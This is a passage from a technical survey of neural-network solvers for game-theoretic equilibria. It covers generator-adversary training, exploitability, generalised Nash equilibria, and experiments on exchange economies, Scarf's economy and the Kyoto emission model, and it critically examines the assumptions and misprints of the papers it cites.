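| Grab the dollar | 0.26 | 0.00005 | 2.5 s |
| War of attrition | 0.34 | 0.0000003 | 2.8 s |
| Bertrand oligopoly | 0.32 | 0.0003 | 1.0 s |
| Majority voting | 0.47 | 0.000006 | not reached in 100,000 steps |

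The timings exclude training, so the network saves time overall only if there are enough games to solve. If training took an hour, the network would have to solve about 170,000 games like the traveller's dilemma before it beat replicator dynamics. In majority voting, the fastest method that matched the network took 44 seconds for the 200 games, so the break-even point would be about 16,000 games.

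Two classical algorithms for two-player games finished sooner when they started from the network's output than from a random profile. Neither algorithm ever returns a worse profile than the one it starts from.

Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, trained a Neural Equilibrium Solver for correlated equilibria and for the looser coarse correlated equilibria, in which a player must decide whether to deviate before seeing a recommended action. In two-player zero-sum games, each player's marginal strategy in a coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the solver can also be used to compute Nash equilibria for those games.

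A correlated equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of actions, and three players with ten actions each have 1,000 combinations. The network for coarse correlated equilibria outputs one non-negative number for each action a player could deviate to, 30 in all. A formula converts these numbers into probabilities, giving lower probability to combinations where a deviation with a large number would be profitable. If the expected gain from a deviation exceeds the tolerance, gradient descent raises that deviation's number. Training needs no games solved in advance, because the program computes the gain from the payoffs and the current probabilities.

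The network is equivariant, meaning that reordering the players or their actions reorders the output in the same way. Training on one 8-by-8 game is therefore equivalent to training on all its reordered versions, of which there can be more than three billion. The number of weights does not depend on the number of actions, so the same network can take games of different sizes. It solved a batch of 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, while an iterative solver took about 0.05 seconds for one game.

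A network that Marris and colleagues trained on 8-by-8 games transferred well to larger games but failed on 4-by-4 games. On games with 16, 32 and 64 actions per player, the players' total remaining gain from deviating was zero to four decimal places. On 4-by-4 games it was 4.44, about four times the gain when all combinations of actions are equally likely. Memory limits the method for large games, because the network's internal layers have the same shape as the payoff table.

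### Which equilibrium the network returns

If the generator is trained only to minimize exploitability, which equilibrium it finds in a game with several depends on the network's starting weights, the order of the training games and the network's design. Its choices for similar games are linked, because its output changes gradually as the game changes and cannot jump from one equilibrium to another without passing through the strategy profiles in between.

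Marris and colleagues specify which equilibrium the network should find. Their objective rewards a high total payoff and penalises distance from a target distribution, which the user can set to uniform. The correlated equilibria of a game form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also one, and the penalty makes exactly one of them best. The network can therefore learn to find that equilibrium without training on solved games. On games of a different size from those it was trained on, it found an equilibrium more reliably than it found the chosen one. On 16-by-16 games, a network trained on 8-by-8 games placed about 11% of the probability differently from the chosen equilibrium, compared with 0.3% for a network trained on 16-by-16 games.

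This does not carry over to Nash equilibria in general-sum games. In chicken, the average of two Nash equilibria is the profile with an exploitability of 2 described above, so the set of Nash equilibria is not convex. A designer can still add the players' total payoff to the loss, but the generator may then produce profiles with higher payoffs that are somewhat exploitable, and several profiles may achieve the same lowest loss.

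An equivariant design restricts the choice further, as Duan, Ma and Deng (2023) show in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*. In the earlier coordination game, both players receive 1 for choosing the same action. Swapping the names of both players' actions leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the network must give the same output. If the network is equivariant in a player's own actions and ignores the order of the opponent's, the swap must also exchange the two probabilities in each player's strategy. Both requirements hold only if each player chooses each action with probability 1/2. This is an equilibrium, but each player receives 1/2 on average, and the network can never return either of the equilibria in which both receive 1.

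The loss can be much larger if the game has a third action. A player who chooses it gets 0.51 if the other player chooses one of the first two, and 0.01 if both choose it. A player who chooses one of the first two gets nothing if the other chooses the third. It is still an equilibrium for both players to choose the same one of the first two actions, with a total payoff of 2, but an equivariant network cannot return it. Mixing equally over the first two actions is no longer an equilibrium, because it earns each player 0.5 and deviating to the third action earns 0.51. The only exact equilibrium the network can return is for both players to choose the third action, with a total payoff of 0.02.

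Randomly drawn games almost never have an exact symmetry like this. But a network whose output changes gradually gives nearly the same answer when one of the payoffs of 1 in the coordination game becomes 1.01, so the restriction also affects games that are almost symmetric. An ordinary network avoids this restriction because it can treat the first action in the list differently from the second, but it needs more training games. The 2023 analysis proves that equivariance can only lower the number of games its bounds require. In two-player zero-sum games, averaging a network's answers over all relabellings also never raises its expected exploitability if every relabelling of a game is equally likely.

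### One adversary for every game

Training on exact exploitability works when the best responses come from a table. With continuous actions, each game in the batch requires an optimisation at every step, so 10,000 steps with 200 games each require optimisations for two million games. *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* replaces these optimisations with a single adversary network, which takes the game and the proposed profile and returns a deviation for each player.

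The justification is an identity about averages. Let *h* be the generator, so that *h*(*G*) is its profile for game *G*, and let *f* be any function that assigns a feasible deviation profile to each game. Then

E[φ(*h*(*G*))] = max over *f* of E[ψ(*h*(*G*), *f*(*G*))],

where E is the average over games, and φ and ψ use the payoffs of *G*. To prove this, hold *h* fixed. Since ψ is at most φ in each game, its average is at most the average exploitability. The function that returns the best deviations for every game reaches this limit in all games simultaneously. The maximum is therefore over one function instead of a separate deviation for each game, and a network can approximate that function.

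The adversary needs the game as an input. Suppose the generator proposes (0, 0) for two games from the matching-pennies family, with fees of 0.5 and −0.5. The cumulative regret, *p*′(*q* − *t*) − *p*(*q*′ − *t*), is then −0.5*p*′ in the first game and 0.5*p*′ in the second. An adversary that chose the same deviation in both games would average zero regret for any choice of *p*′, so the generator would appear to have solved both. An adversary that chooses *p*′ = −1 in the first and *p*′ = 1 in the second gets 0.5 in each, which is the true exploitability.

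The identity holds for a fixed generator, but the generator changes during training and the best deviations change with it. The adversary network therefore also takes the proposed profile as input. In the example, the adversary could learn to choose *p*′ according to the sign of *q* − *t*, which stays correct whatever profile the generator proposes. The identity also assumes *f* can be any function. A real network may miss some of the best deviations, so its average regret is only a lower bound on the average exploitability.

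### Stochastic exploitability descent

The training algorithm is a nested descent-ascent loop applied to the weights of the two networks. The user chooses the batch size, the step sizes, the number *T*ₕ of generator steps and the number *T*_f of adversary steps for each of them. Each pass through the outer loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of games from the training set.
2. Compute the generator's profile for each game, the adversary's deviations from it and the cumulative regret. Average the regret over the batch and move the generator's weights one step down its gradient.
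3. Draw another batch and move the adversary's weights one step up the gradient of the average regret, with the generator held fixed. Repeat this *T*_f times with a new batch each time.
4. Keep the adversary's new weights for the next pass.

In step 2, the gradient includes the path through the adversary, because the profile is one of the adversary's inputs. Each pass updates the generator first, against the adversary from the previous pass.

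In the fee games, for example, this produces one solver for the whole family. Suppose the generator has a single weight *w* and proposes (0, *wt*), so that *w* = 1 solves every game, and the adversary has a single weight *v* and responds with *p*′ = *v*(*q* − *t*). The cumulative regret is then *v*(*w* − 1)²*t*². For a batch with *t* = 0.5 and *t* = −0.3, the average of *t*² is 0.17. Starting from *w* = 0 and *v* = 1 with step sizes of 1, the first pass moves *w* to 0.34 and *v* to 1.07, and the second moves *w* to 0.58. After these two passes, the exploitability in a game with *t* = 0.8, which was never in a batch, falls from 0.8 to 0.34. It tends to zero as *w* approaches 1.

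The 2023 preprint of *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* also reset the adversary's weights to zero before each inner loop. This can work for the adversaries its theorem covered, whose outputs are linear in their weights apart from a constant. In a typical network with hidden layers, zero weights block almost all of the gradient, so the adversary would barely learn. The 2024 version drops the reset.

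For economies with three consumers and five goods, the paper used this recipe:

- 5,000 randomly generated economies, of which 500 were for validation and 500 for testing;
- a warm-up of 10,000 adversary steps on random economies and random profiles, before any generator step;
- 10,000 generator steps, each with one adversary step;
- batches of 200 games;
- the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight.

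Without the warm-up, the order of the algorithm would make the first generator step follow an untrained adversary. The adversary also learns from random profiles how to respond to proposals that a half-trained generator may make. With 4,000 training economies, 10,000 batches amount to 500 passes through the data.

The learning rates came from a search on the validation games, and no single ratio of the adversary's rate to the generator's worked for all the games. The adversary's rate was 1,000 times the generator's in one type of economy and a tenth of it in two others. Those two cases fit poorly with the usual advice that the adversary should learn faster. A user with a new family of games will probably need to repeat the search.

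### Two theorems and their assumptions

The convergence theorem in the 2024 version says that after *T*ₕ generator steps, the smallest squared length of the gradient of the average exploitability is on average at most of order

log(*T*ₕ)/√*T*ₕ + ε,

if each generator step comes with about 1/ε adversary steps. The step sizes must shrink as 1/√*t* for the generator and as 1/*s* for the adversary, where *t* and *s* count their steps. Bringing the squared length down to ε takes about 1/ε² generator steps and so about 1/ε³ adversary steps, ignoring logarithms. The paper's contrast with 1/ε⁶ for other methods has the same flaw as Goktas and Greenwald's, and for the length of the gradient the new rate is also 1/ε⁶.

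The recipe is far from meeting these conditions. With one adversary step per generator step, the theorem's error bound is of order one, which is too large to be useful. The theorem also requires each player's payoff to be strongly concave in their own action, but payoffs in finite games are linear in a mixed strategy. The distance penalty would make them strongly concave, but the experiments did not use it because training worked better without it.

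Another assumption is that, for each game, different weights produce different profiles. Smooth networks can satisfy this only if they have no more weights than there are numbers in the profile. The economy generator had 20,855 weights and returned 20 numbers (15 quantities and five prices). In a standard network, exchanging two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so different weights often give the same profile.

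The assumption also seems too weak for the proof, which needs the adversary's steps to reach the best weights. They do if the output is linear in the weights, as in the 2023 version, but they can fail to otherwise. For example, suppose an adversary with one weight *v* returns the deviations (*v*, *v*²), the best deviations are (0.2, 2), and the regret falls with the squared distance from them. Different weights give different deviations, as the theorem requires. Ascent from *v* = 1 ends at about 1.26, where the squared distance is 1.29, but ascent from *v* = −1 stops at about −1.19, where it is 2.27.

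This kind of argument does hold in the opposite case, where the adversary has enough weights to adjust its answer to each training game independently. For 4,000 economies that would take tens of thousands of weights, but the adversaries had only 6,775 to 14,125.

Even where the theorem holds, sharing one generator across games gives training another way to get stuck. Suppose a generator for the fee games could only return a constant (0, *c*), and the fees were 0.5 and −0.5. The average exploitability would be 0.5 for every *c* between −0.5 and 0.5, because moving *c* closer to one game's equilibrium moves it the same distance away from the other's. The gradient would therefore be zero throughout that range, even though at most one of the two games would be solved.

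The sample-complexity theorem concerns new games. It says that the average cumulative regret on the training set is within ε of the average over the whole distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training games is at least of order

(1/ε²) · log(*N*ₕ*N*_f/δ).

*N*ₕ and *N*_f are covering numbers, which count how many generators and adversaries are needed for every possible generator or adversary to be close to one of them. In the 2024 wording, the generator and adversary can be any functions, so both counts are infinite for an infinite family of games. The 2023 wording is the usable one because it fixes a class of networks in advance.

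The guarantee is far too loose to guide practice with real networks. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, this limits the number of different networks and hence the covering numbers. For the economy generator and the smallest adversary, assuming that the cumulative regret always lies in a range of width 1, this count and the constants in the paper's proof give about seven billion training games for ε = 0.01. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In the traveller's dilemma, *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* reports an average largest gain of about one millionth on both the training and the test games.

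The 2021 paper bounds the true largest gain from deviating, because a payoff table gives exact best responses. The theorem for the generator and adversary bounds only the regret that the adversary finds. If the adversary misses the same deviation in training and in new games, the two averages of the regret it finds agree, but both are too low.

### Newer solvers

Work in 2026 has changed the source of the best responses, the type of model that proposes the profile, and what happens to the profile afterwards.

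In *Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026) remove the adversary from generator training. They first sample games and profiles, compute each player's best response and record only the payoff it earns. They then train a set of networks to predict this payoff, and train the generator against the predictions. In the fee games, the payoffs to learn are |*q* − *t*| for player 1 and |*p*| + *pt* for player 2. A profile may have several best responses, or the best response may jump as the profile changes, but the best-response payoff is unique and, in well-behaved games, changes continuously. Generator training becomes ordinary minimisation, which avoids the cycling that can occur when two networks train against each other.

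The generator can exploit errors in the predictions. If a network predicts a best payoff that is 0.1 too low at some equilibrium, the estimated gain there is −0.1, although a true gain can't be negative, and training steers the generator towards profiles with such errors. Bemporad and Tatarenko therefore count only positive estimated gains. This removes the reward for negative estimates, but a profile where a player could gain 0.1 may still look like an equilibrium if the predicted best payoff is too low. The predictions also stay fixed while the generator trains, so they need to be accurate for the profiles it ends up proposing.

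The method does not assume concave payoffs, and it returns a profile even for games that have no equilibrium. The trained networks ran several orders of magnitude faster than solvers that solve each game from scratch. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a family of games has an equilibrium that changes continuously with the games' parameters, so a continuous network can represent it.

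*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as the generator. Each training step draws a new two-player zero-sum game with whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9, then rescales the payoffs. The model receives the payoff table as text and writes a mixed strategy for each player. To compute its reward, the exploitability is divided by twice the payoff range and the result is subtracted from 1. In matching pennies, the profile (0.4, 0.2) would get 0.85 and the equilibrium 1. Exploitability in a zero-sum game cannot exceed the payoff range, so even the worst valid answer gets 0.5. Drawing new games at every step prevents the model from memorising answers. There is no adversary to train because the games are finite.

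When payoffs must be estimated from data, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* uses a loss designed to be insensitive to estimation errors. These errors affect the bound on average exploitability only through higher-order terms, so under the paper's assumptions exploitability falls at the same rate as if the payoffs were known. Inserting the estimates into the ordinary loss would leave a larger error term.

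Sun and colleagues use the network's profile only as a starting point for a solver that switches between methods, and they train the network to suit that solver. They add noise to the starting profiles, run the solver from each one and fit a model that predicts the resulting score. They then train the network using this model, because the discrete switches between methods prevent ordinary gradient training through the solver. Switching methods during a run improved the score by 11.7% to 14.6% over choosing one method per game. In one 5-by-5 game, extragradient began to oscillate, and switching to fictitious play cut the exploitability accumulated over the run by 69%.

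Their network for starting profiles is equivariant, so it has the same limitation as the solvers described above. In the coordination game, it would start both players at probability 1/2, where exploitability is zero. A solver that follows the payoff gradients would stay there.

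## Games in which players limit each other's choices

In most of the games so far, each player could choose from the same strategies whatever the others did. In many economic models, though, one player's choice limits what others can choose. What a consumer can buy depends on prices that someone else sets, and firms that share a pipeline cannot together pump more than it can carry. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu introduced the general form of these models, now called a pseudo-game, in 1954. The limits add new equilibria and can make the slope of exploitability grow without bound.

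### Generalised Nash equilibria

In a pseudo-game, each player has a payoff and a set of allowed actions that depends on the other players' actions. The players choose simultaneously, not in turn as in chess. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a profile of actions in which every player's action is allowed and no player can gain by switching to another allowed action. Exploitability is still the sum of the most each player could gain by switching, but only switches to allowed actions count.

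Suppose a referee in matching pennies requires *p* + *q* ≥ 0.5, so that the two coins together show heads at least 1.25 times per round on average. This rule excludes the old equilibrium (0, 0). If *p* is positive, player 2 wants *q* as low as possible, which is 0.5 − *p*. If *q* is then negative, player 1 wants *p* as low as possible, which is 0.5 − *q*, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Every profile (*p*, 0.5 − *p*) with *p* between 0.5 and 1 is therefore an equilibrium. At (0.8, −0.3), player 1 loses 0.24 and would do better with a lower *p*, but the rule forbids that while player 2 stays at −0.3.

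Player 1's payoff is 0 at one end of this range and −0.5 at the other. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, but this can fail when the players share even one limit.

The limits need not be shared. In *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in Non-Monotone Games with Quadratic Costs* (2025), each player has its own linear constraints that involve the others' actions.

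### Why penalties can give the wrong equilibria

Letting players choose anything and giving them a very low payoff for breaking a limit can fail. *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* gives an example in its appendix. Two players each ask for a share of a cake, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the shares may not add up to more than 1. Player *i* receives *x*ᵢ² − 1/(1 − *x*ⱼ²), where *j* is the other player, so each player gains from a larger share and loses when the other's share grows. The generalised equilibria are exactly the divisions that use up the whole cake.

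If the limit is dropped and both payoffs are set to minus infinity whenever the requests exceed the cake, the profile (1, 1), where both players ask for everything, becomes an equilibrium. A player whose opponent asks for the whole cake gets minus infinity whatever they do, so neither can gain by changing. The appendix also lists profiles such as (0.5, 1) as equilibria of this game, but this is a mistake, because player 2 could cut their request to 0.5 and receive about −1.08 instead of minus infinity.

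The failure does not depend on the odd payoffs. If each player wants more cake and both get nothing when they together ask for too much, (1, 1) is again an equilibrium. A penalty that grows with the excess can work if it is strong enough. Suppose a player's payoff is their share minus *c* times the excess. With *c* = 2 the equilibria are the correct divisions, while with *c* = 0.5 both players ask for the whole cake. In most games nobody knows the required strength in advance, and a strong penalty creates a sharp kink in the payoff that slows gradient methods. Some penalty methods have proven convergence rates, including AMPQP, the comparison method in Goktas and Greenwald's experiments, but they tend to be numerically unstable.

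### Variational equilibria

When a game has a range of equilibria, researchers often look for a variational equilibrium, which is a jointly feasible profile *a* such that ψ(*a*, *b*) ≤ 0 for every jointly feasible profile *b*. The deviations in *b* must be compatible with each other but need not be compatible with *a*.

In the pennies game with the referee, (0.8, −0.3) is not a variational equilibrium, as a comparison with the allowed profile (1, −0.5) shows. Player 1 would lose 0.06 by moving alone to 1, and player 2 would gain 0.16 by moving alone to −0.5, although the rule forbids player 2's move while player 1 stays at 0.8. Together these changes give a net gain of 0.1. The only variational equilibrium is (1, −0.5).

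*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* instead defines a variational equilibrium by testing each player separately against every action that occurs in some allowed profile. By this definition the game has no variational equilibrium, since player 1 would leave (1, −0.5) for *p* = −0.5. Yet the same appendix states that one exists whenever the jointly feasible profiles form a convex set. That statement fits the definition by the sum, which Bemporad and Tatarenko's variational inequality also expresses when payoffs are concave.

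A game with several generalised equilibria often has only one variational equilibrium. For games with shared convex limits, Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, cite strong monotonicity as a standard sufficient condition for the variational equilibrium to be unique. The cake example satisfies this condition if the payoffs are changed to *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ²/2. Every full division of the cake is then a generalised equilibrium, but the only variational equilibrium gives each player half.

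However, the choice depends on the units of payoff. Doubling player 2's payoff changes neither the players' incentives nor the generalised equilibria, but it moves the variational equilibrium to shares of 1/3 and 2/3. Choosing the variational equilibrium therefore means treating the players' payoffs as comparable, which an economist may not want to do.

### Exploitability with unbounded slopes

Let two players choose actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ between 0 and 1, and let each player's payoff be their own action. Neither may exceed the square root of the other's action. Each player's best response is to go up to the cap, so

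φ = √*a*₁ + √*a*₂ − *a*₁ − *a*₂.

The equilibria are (0, 0), where each player's cap is zero, and (1, 1). The slope of φ in *a*ᵢ is 1/(2√*a*ᵢ) − 1, which is 4 at *a*ᵢ = 0.01 and 49 at *a*ᵢ = 0.0001, and grows without limit as the action approaches zero. Near zero, a tiny increase in one player's action raises the other's cap by much more. The payoffs and constraints are smooth, so this steepness comes entirely from the moving cap. If one generator serves many games, a single game with an action near zero can dominate the gradient of the whole batch.

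The function φ also peaks at (1/4, 1/4), where both slopes are zero. Each player could double their action to 1/2 there, so exploitability is 0.5, the highest value φ takes. Small downhill steps from (0.2, 0.2) lead to (0, 0), where both players get nothing, and steps from (0.3, 0.3) lead to (1, 1).

Another problem with the formula is that it is zero at (0, 1), which is not allowed. Player 2's cap there is 0, so switching to the "best response" lowers player 2's payoff by 1, which cancels the 1 that player 1 could gain. In the simple cake game, the forbidden profile (1, 1) has an exploitability of −2, since each player's only allowed request is zero. Exploitability is a valid measure only at profiles that satisfy the limits, and a generator free to break them could lower its loss by doing so.

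### What a learned adversary changes

*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* avoids the infinite slopes by training on ψ with an adversary network. In the square-root game, ψ = *b*₁ + *b*₂ − *a*₁ − *a*₂, which has a bounded slope in each of the four variables. The generator's gradient also passes through the adversary, whose slope is bounded too if the network is smooth.

Suppose the network has learned the responses *b*₁ = √(*a*₂ + 0.01) − 0.1 and *b*₂ = √(*a*₁ + 0.01) − 0.1. These never exceed the caps, and their slope is at most 5, so the generator's gradient is at most 4 in each coordinate. But at (0.8, 0.8) this adversary finds no gain, although each player could gain 0.094. Replacing 0.1 by 0.01, and 0.01 by 0.0001, shrinks the missed gain to about 0.01 but raises the largest gradient to 49. A learned adversary thus bounds the slope, but the bound grows as the network gets closer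 to the true best response, and the hump near 1/4 remains.

Aiming for a variational equilibrium removes both problems in this game. The adversary then chooses *b* from the jointly feasible set, which does not depend on *a*. The best choice is always (1, 1), so the loss becomes 2 − *a*₁ − *a*₂, which has a constant slope and no hump and is zero only at (1, 1). More generally, a fixed set of deviations keeps the slope bounded whenever the payoffs are smooth, and the envelope shortcut from the section on best responses applies again. But a variational equilibrium is guaranteed to exist only if the jointly feasible profiles form a convex set, and in market models they usually do not.

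### Networks that can only output allowed profiles

Both networks have to keep their outputs within the limits, and the simplest way to ensure this is to build the limits into the last layer. For example, suppose a consumer with a budget of 1 faces prices of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The network ends in a softmax, and the program treats its outputs as shares of the budget. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 buy quantities of 2, 1 and 0.6, which cost exactly 1. The purchases are affordable whatever the network's weights. The generator has to compute the prices first, because they determine the budgets. The adversary then uses the same construction at the generator's prices.

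When limits apply to all players jointly, the solver builds the players' choices from the corners of the allowed set. If the limits are linear and the allowed set is bounded, the set is a polytope, and every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. The allowed cake requests form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on these corners give the requests (0.5, 0.3). The network outputs the weights through a softmax, so its answer always lies in the triangle.

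If the adversary uses the same corners, its deviations are jointly feasible, so training targets a variational equilibrium. Suppose each player wants more cake and the current requests are (0.5, 0.3). Deviating alone, each player could take the remaining 0.2, for a total gain of 0.4. Jointly feasible requests add up to at most 1, however, so an adversary that mixes corners can achieve a total gain of only 0.2.

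Listing the corners is practical only for small problems. A program has to compute them for every game, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions. A box in 20 dimensions has more than a million corners.

Bemporad and Tatarenko's solver, which replaces the adversary with predicted best payoffs, handles general constraints by penalising violations in its training loss. The trained network may still violate a constraint slightly. Users can correct this by moving its answer to the nearest allowed profile, which takes an extra optimisation for each game. In later work on monotone games, Bemporad and Tatarenko learn the payoffs and compute the equilibrium with a standard solver. One version of the method forces the learned game to be monotone for every value of its parameters. The solver can then satisfy the constraints exactly, and users can add new convex constraints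 after training. However, each game needs a run of the solver, and the learned game can only approximate a real game that is not monotone.

### Markets as pseudo-games

The main test of the generator and adversary was the exchange economy, in which consumers trade goods they own. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases where each consumer buys the best bundle they can afford given the value of their own goods, demand for each good is at most its supply, and any good left over has a price of zero.

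To turn this into a pseudo-game, Arrow and Debreu added a player who sets the prices, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The price-setter's payoff is the value of excess demand, which is the sum over goods of the price times the difference between demand and supply. If every consumer spends their whole budget, this payoff is zero. If there were a shortage of some good, the price-setter could get a positive payoff by setting that good's price to 1 and all other prices to 0. So when the price-setter has nothing to gain, there are no shortages, and every good in surplus must have a price of zero because the payoff is zero. These are the market conditions for a competitive equilibrium.

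For example, suppose that demand for one good exceeds supply by 0.3, demand for another falls short by 0.1, and their prices are 0.25 and 0.75. The price-setter's payoff is 0.075 − 0.075 = 0, and changing the prices to 1 and 0 would raise it to 0.3.

The allowed profiles do not form a convex set. Suppose a consumer owns one unit of good 1. At prices (1, 0), the bundle (1, 5) is affordable because good 2 is free. At prices (0, 1), the bundle (5, 0) is affordable because good 1 is free. The average of the two bundles, (3, 2.5), costs 2.75 at the average prices, (0.5, 0.5), but the budget is only 0.5. So the method of mixing corners does not apply, and neither do the guarantees for monotone or jointly convex pseudo-games.

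### Results for exchange economies

*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* applies the training recipe from the last section to six types of economy, which differ in consumers' tastes. With linear utility, each unit of a good adds a fixed amount of utility. Cobb–Douglas consumers spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, and Leontief consumers want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The more general CES family has a parameter ρ that runs from perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) through Cobb–Douglas (ρ near 0) to fixed proportions (ρ near minus infinity).

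The team compared the network with two methods that solve each economy separately. Tâtonnement, which Léon Walras proposed in the nineteenth century, raises the price of goods in short supply and lowers the price of goods in surplus. At each step, consumers buy what is best for them at the current prices. Exploitability descent, from Goktas and Greenwald, uses the gradient of exploitability to update prices and purchases together. For each of these two methods and each type of economy, the team tried nine step sizes, from 1 down to 0.0001, and chose the one that worked best on the validation economies.

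| Type of economy | Lowest average exploitability on test economies |
|---|---|
| Linear | network |
| Cobb–Douglas | network, although tâtonnement did better on the distribution of results |
| Leontief | network |
| CES with substitutes (ρ from 0.5 to 1) | tâtonnement |
| CES with complements (ρ from −1.25 to −0.75) | network |
| CES with both kinds of consumer | network |

Tâtonnement did well where theory predicts it would, for CES consumers with ρ at least 0 and below 1, where it provably converges. This range includes Cobb–Douglas and nearly all of the substitutes. Even in this range, the network's normalised exploitability was 0.005. The team interprets scores this low as beating at least 99% of all profiles, but the score is measured relative to the average profile, so it does not give a profile's rank.

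The split result for Cobb–Douglas suggests that tâtonnement solved many of the economies very accurately and did badly on some. The team attributes this to the baseline using one step-size schedule for every economy, although the step size that guarantees convergence differs between them. The comparison is fair for a platform that must solve thousands of markets without supervision, but someone who needs the equilibrium of one market can tune the step size and would probably do better with tâtonnement.

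The baselines may also have run with a poor step-size schedule. The text describes their step sizes as decreasing, but the formula is *η*√*t*, where *t* counts the iterations, so the hundredth step would be ten times the first. This may only be a misprint for *η*/√*t*, but if the runs used the printed formula, the comparison understates both baselines.

For consumers with any of these tastes, a formula gives the best purchases directly, and tâtonnement relies on such exact demands. The experiment therefore does not show that a learned adversary is necessary. The price-setter's best response also has a formula, which the adversary uses, so only the consumers' part is learned. The results show that this part was accurate enough to train a good generator.

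### The Scarf economy

Tâtonnement can fail completely, as Scarf (1960) showed in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*. In his simplest example, three consumers each own one unit of a different good and want two goods in equal amounts. Consumer 1 owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, consumer 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and consumer 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The only equilibrium has equal prices. The excess demand for good 1 is

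*p*₃/(*p*₃ + *p*₁) − *p*₂/(*p*₁ + *p*₂),

and the other two follow by rotating the subscripts. If each price changes at a rate equal to excess demand, both the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices stay constant. The product is largest when the prices are equal, so prices that start anywhere else circle the equilibrium forever.

The cause is the same as in matching pennies. Near the equilibrium, where all prices equal 1, prices move at right angles to their displacement from the equilibrium, as in simultaneous descent-ascent. With steps of a fixed size *η*, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 3*η*²/16 per step, so the prices spiral outwards. Scarf also built unstable examples with smooth tastes and less extreme ownership, and concluded that instability was probably fairly common. Convergence was already known for markets where all goods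 are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one raises the demand for the others.

*Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* reports a run on Scarf's economy, but the matrix of tastes in its appendix describes a different one, in which consumer 1 wants only good 2, consumer 2 only good 3 and consumer 3 only good 1. In that economy, tâtonnement that starts near the equilibrium converges for any fixed step below 1 (at equilibrium prices of 1). The rows for Scarf's economy are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The matrix is probably misprinted, because prices in the reported run settled into an orbit, as they do in Scarf's economy. The printed economy could produce an orbit only if the steps were too long.

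The team added random noise to the network's prices, which were close to the equilibrium, and started tâtonnement from the result. The prices spiralled out and ended further from the equilibrium than they began. Tâtonnement can thus return a worse profile than the one it starts from, unlike the classical algorithms in the last section, which gained from starting at a network's output. The team attributes the failure to competitive equilibria not being locally stable, but stability also depends on the method. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (2025) describes a version of tâtonnement with extragradient steps, the same remedy that worked for matching pennies, which converged in the Scarf economy and in large random ones.

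The network's success here is limited evidence for the method, because the equilibrium prices are equal and a softmax layer with small starting weights returns nearly equal prices before any training. The generator's learning rate was also about 0.0000033. The Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so over 10,000 steps no weight could move much more than 0.03. An economy with unequal equilibrium prices would have been a harder test.

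### Emission caps under the Kyoto Protocol

The final experiment used Breton, Zaccour and Zahaf's 2006 model of joint implementation, a scheme in the Kyoto Protocol that lets countries earn emission allowances by paying for green projects abroad. Each country chooses its emissions and how much to invest in projects at home and in the other countries. It earns revenue from emitting, pays for its investments and suffers from everyone's net emissions. Its emissions, minus the reductions it has paid for, may not exceed its cap. The total reductions bought in a country also may not exceed that country's emissions, so one country's investment limits what others can buy there.

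No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve this pseudo-game, which is not monotone. The team sampled 12,000 two-country games, with 1,000 each for validation and testing, and drew the parameters between 0.5 and 50. They built both networks from corners, so they searched for a variational equilibrium. The generator had 2,824 weights and the adversary had 1.3 million, whereas in the exchange economies the generator was larger than any of the adversaries.

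The construction needs a bounded set of allowed profiles, but the constraints as printed leave the set unbounded. A country can emit any amount if it invests enough at home to cancel those emissions. Mixtures of corners therefore miss part of the allowed set, including some plausible equilibria, unless the experiment also capped the actions.

To compare their results with theory, the team varied only the two numbers that determine how much revenue each country earns from emissions. Breton and colleagues had worked out which type of equilibrium occurs for most values of these two numbers. Their analysis divides the plane of possible values into six regions, plus an area where the equilibrium is not unique and the theory gives no prediction. The countries' position relative to their caps differs from region to region.

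On unseen games, the network returned the right type of equilibrium except in two regions. In Region 1, both countries should stay strictly below their caps, but the network returned a different type of equilibrium (3a). In Region 2a, one country should be exactly at its cap and the other strictly below, but the network put both at their caps (type 4a). The team argues that these profiles are so close to the correct ones that confusing them hardly changes exploitability, and the low exploitability on randomly drawn games supports this.

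The explanation is plausible, since a country at 99.9% of its cap is nearly the same as one at 100%. But an economist who uses the model to find out whether a cap will bind needs to distinguish the two. The network's softmax also gives every corner some weight, so if any corner lies below the cap, a country can come close to the cap but never reach it exactly. Whether the country counts as "at the cap" then depends on the tolerance.

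## Games played over many steps

In most of the games so far, the players chose only once. In poker, or in an economy where people save, players choose repeatedly, and each choice affects what happens later. A strategy is then a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player may face. Exploitability is defined as before, with policies in place of single actions, but the min-max problem is harder because the adversary must find a whole policy for each player, and a player's payoff is generally no longer concave in the policy.

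### Two models of sequential play

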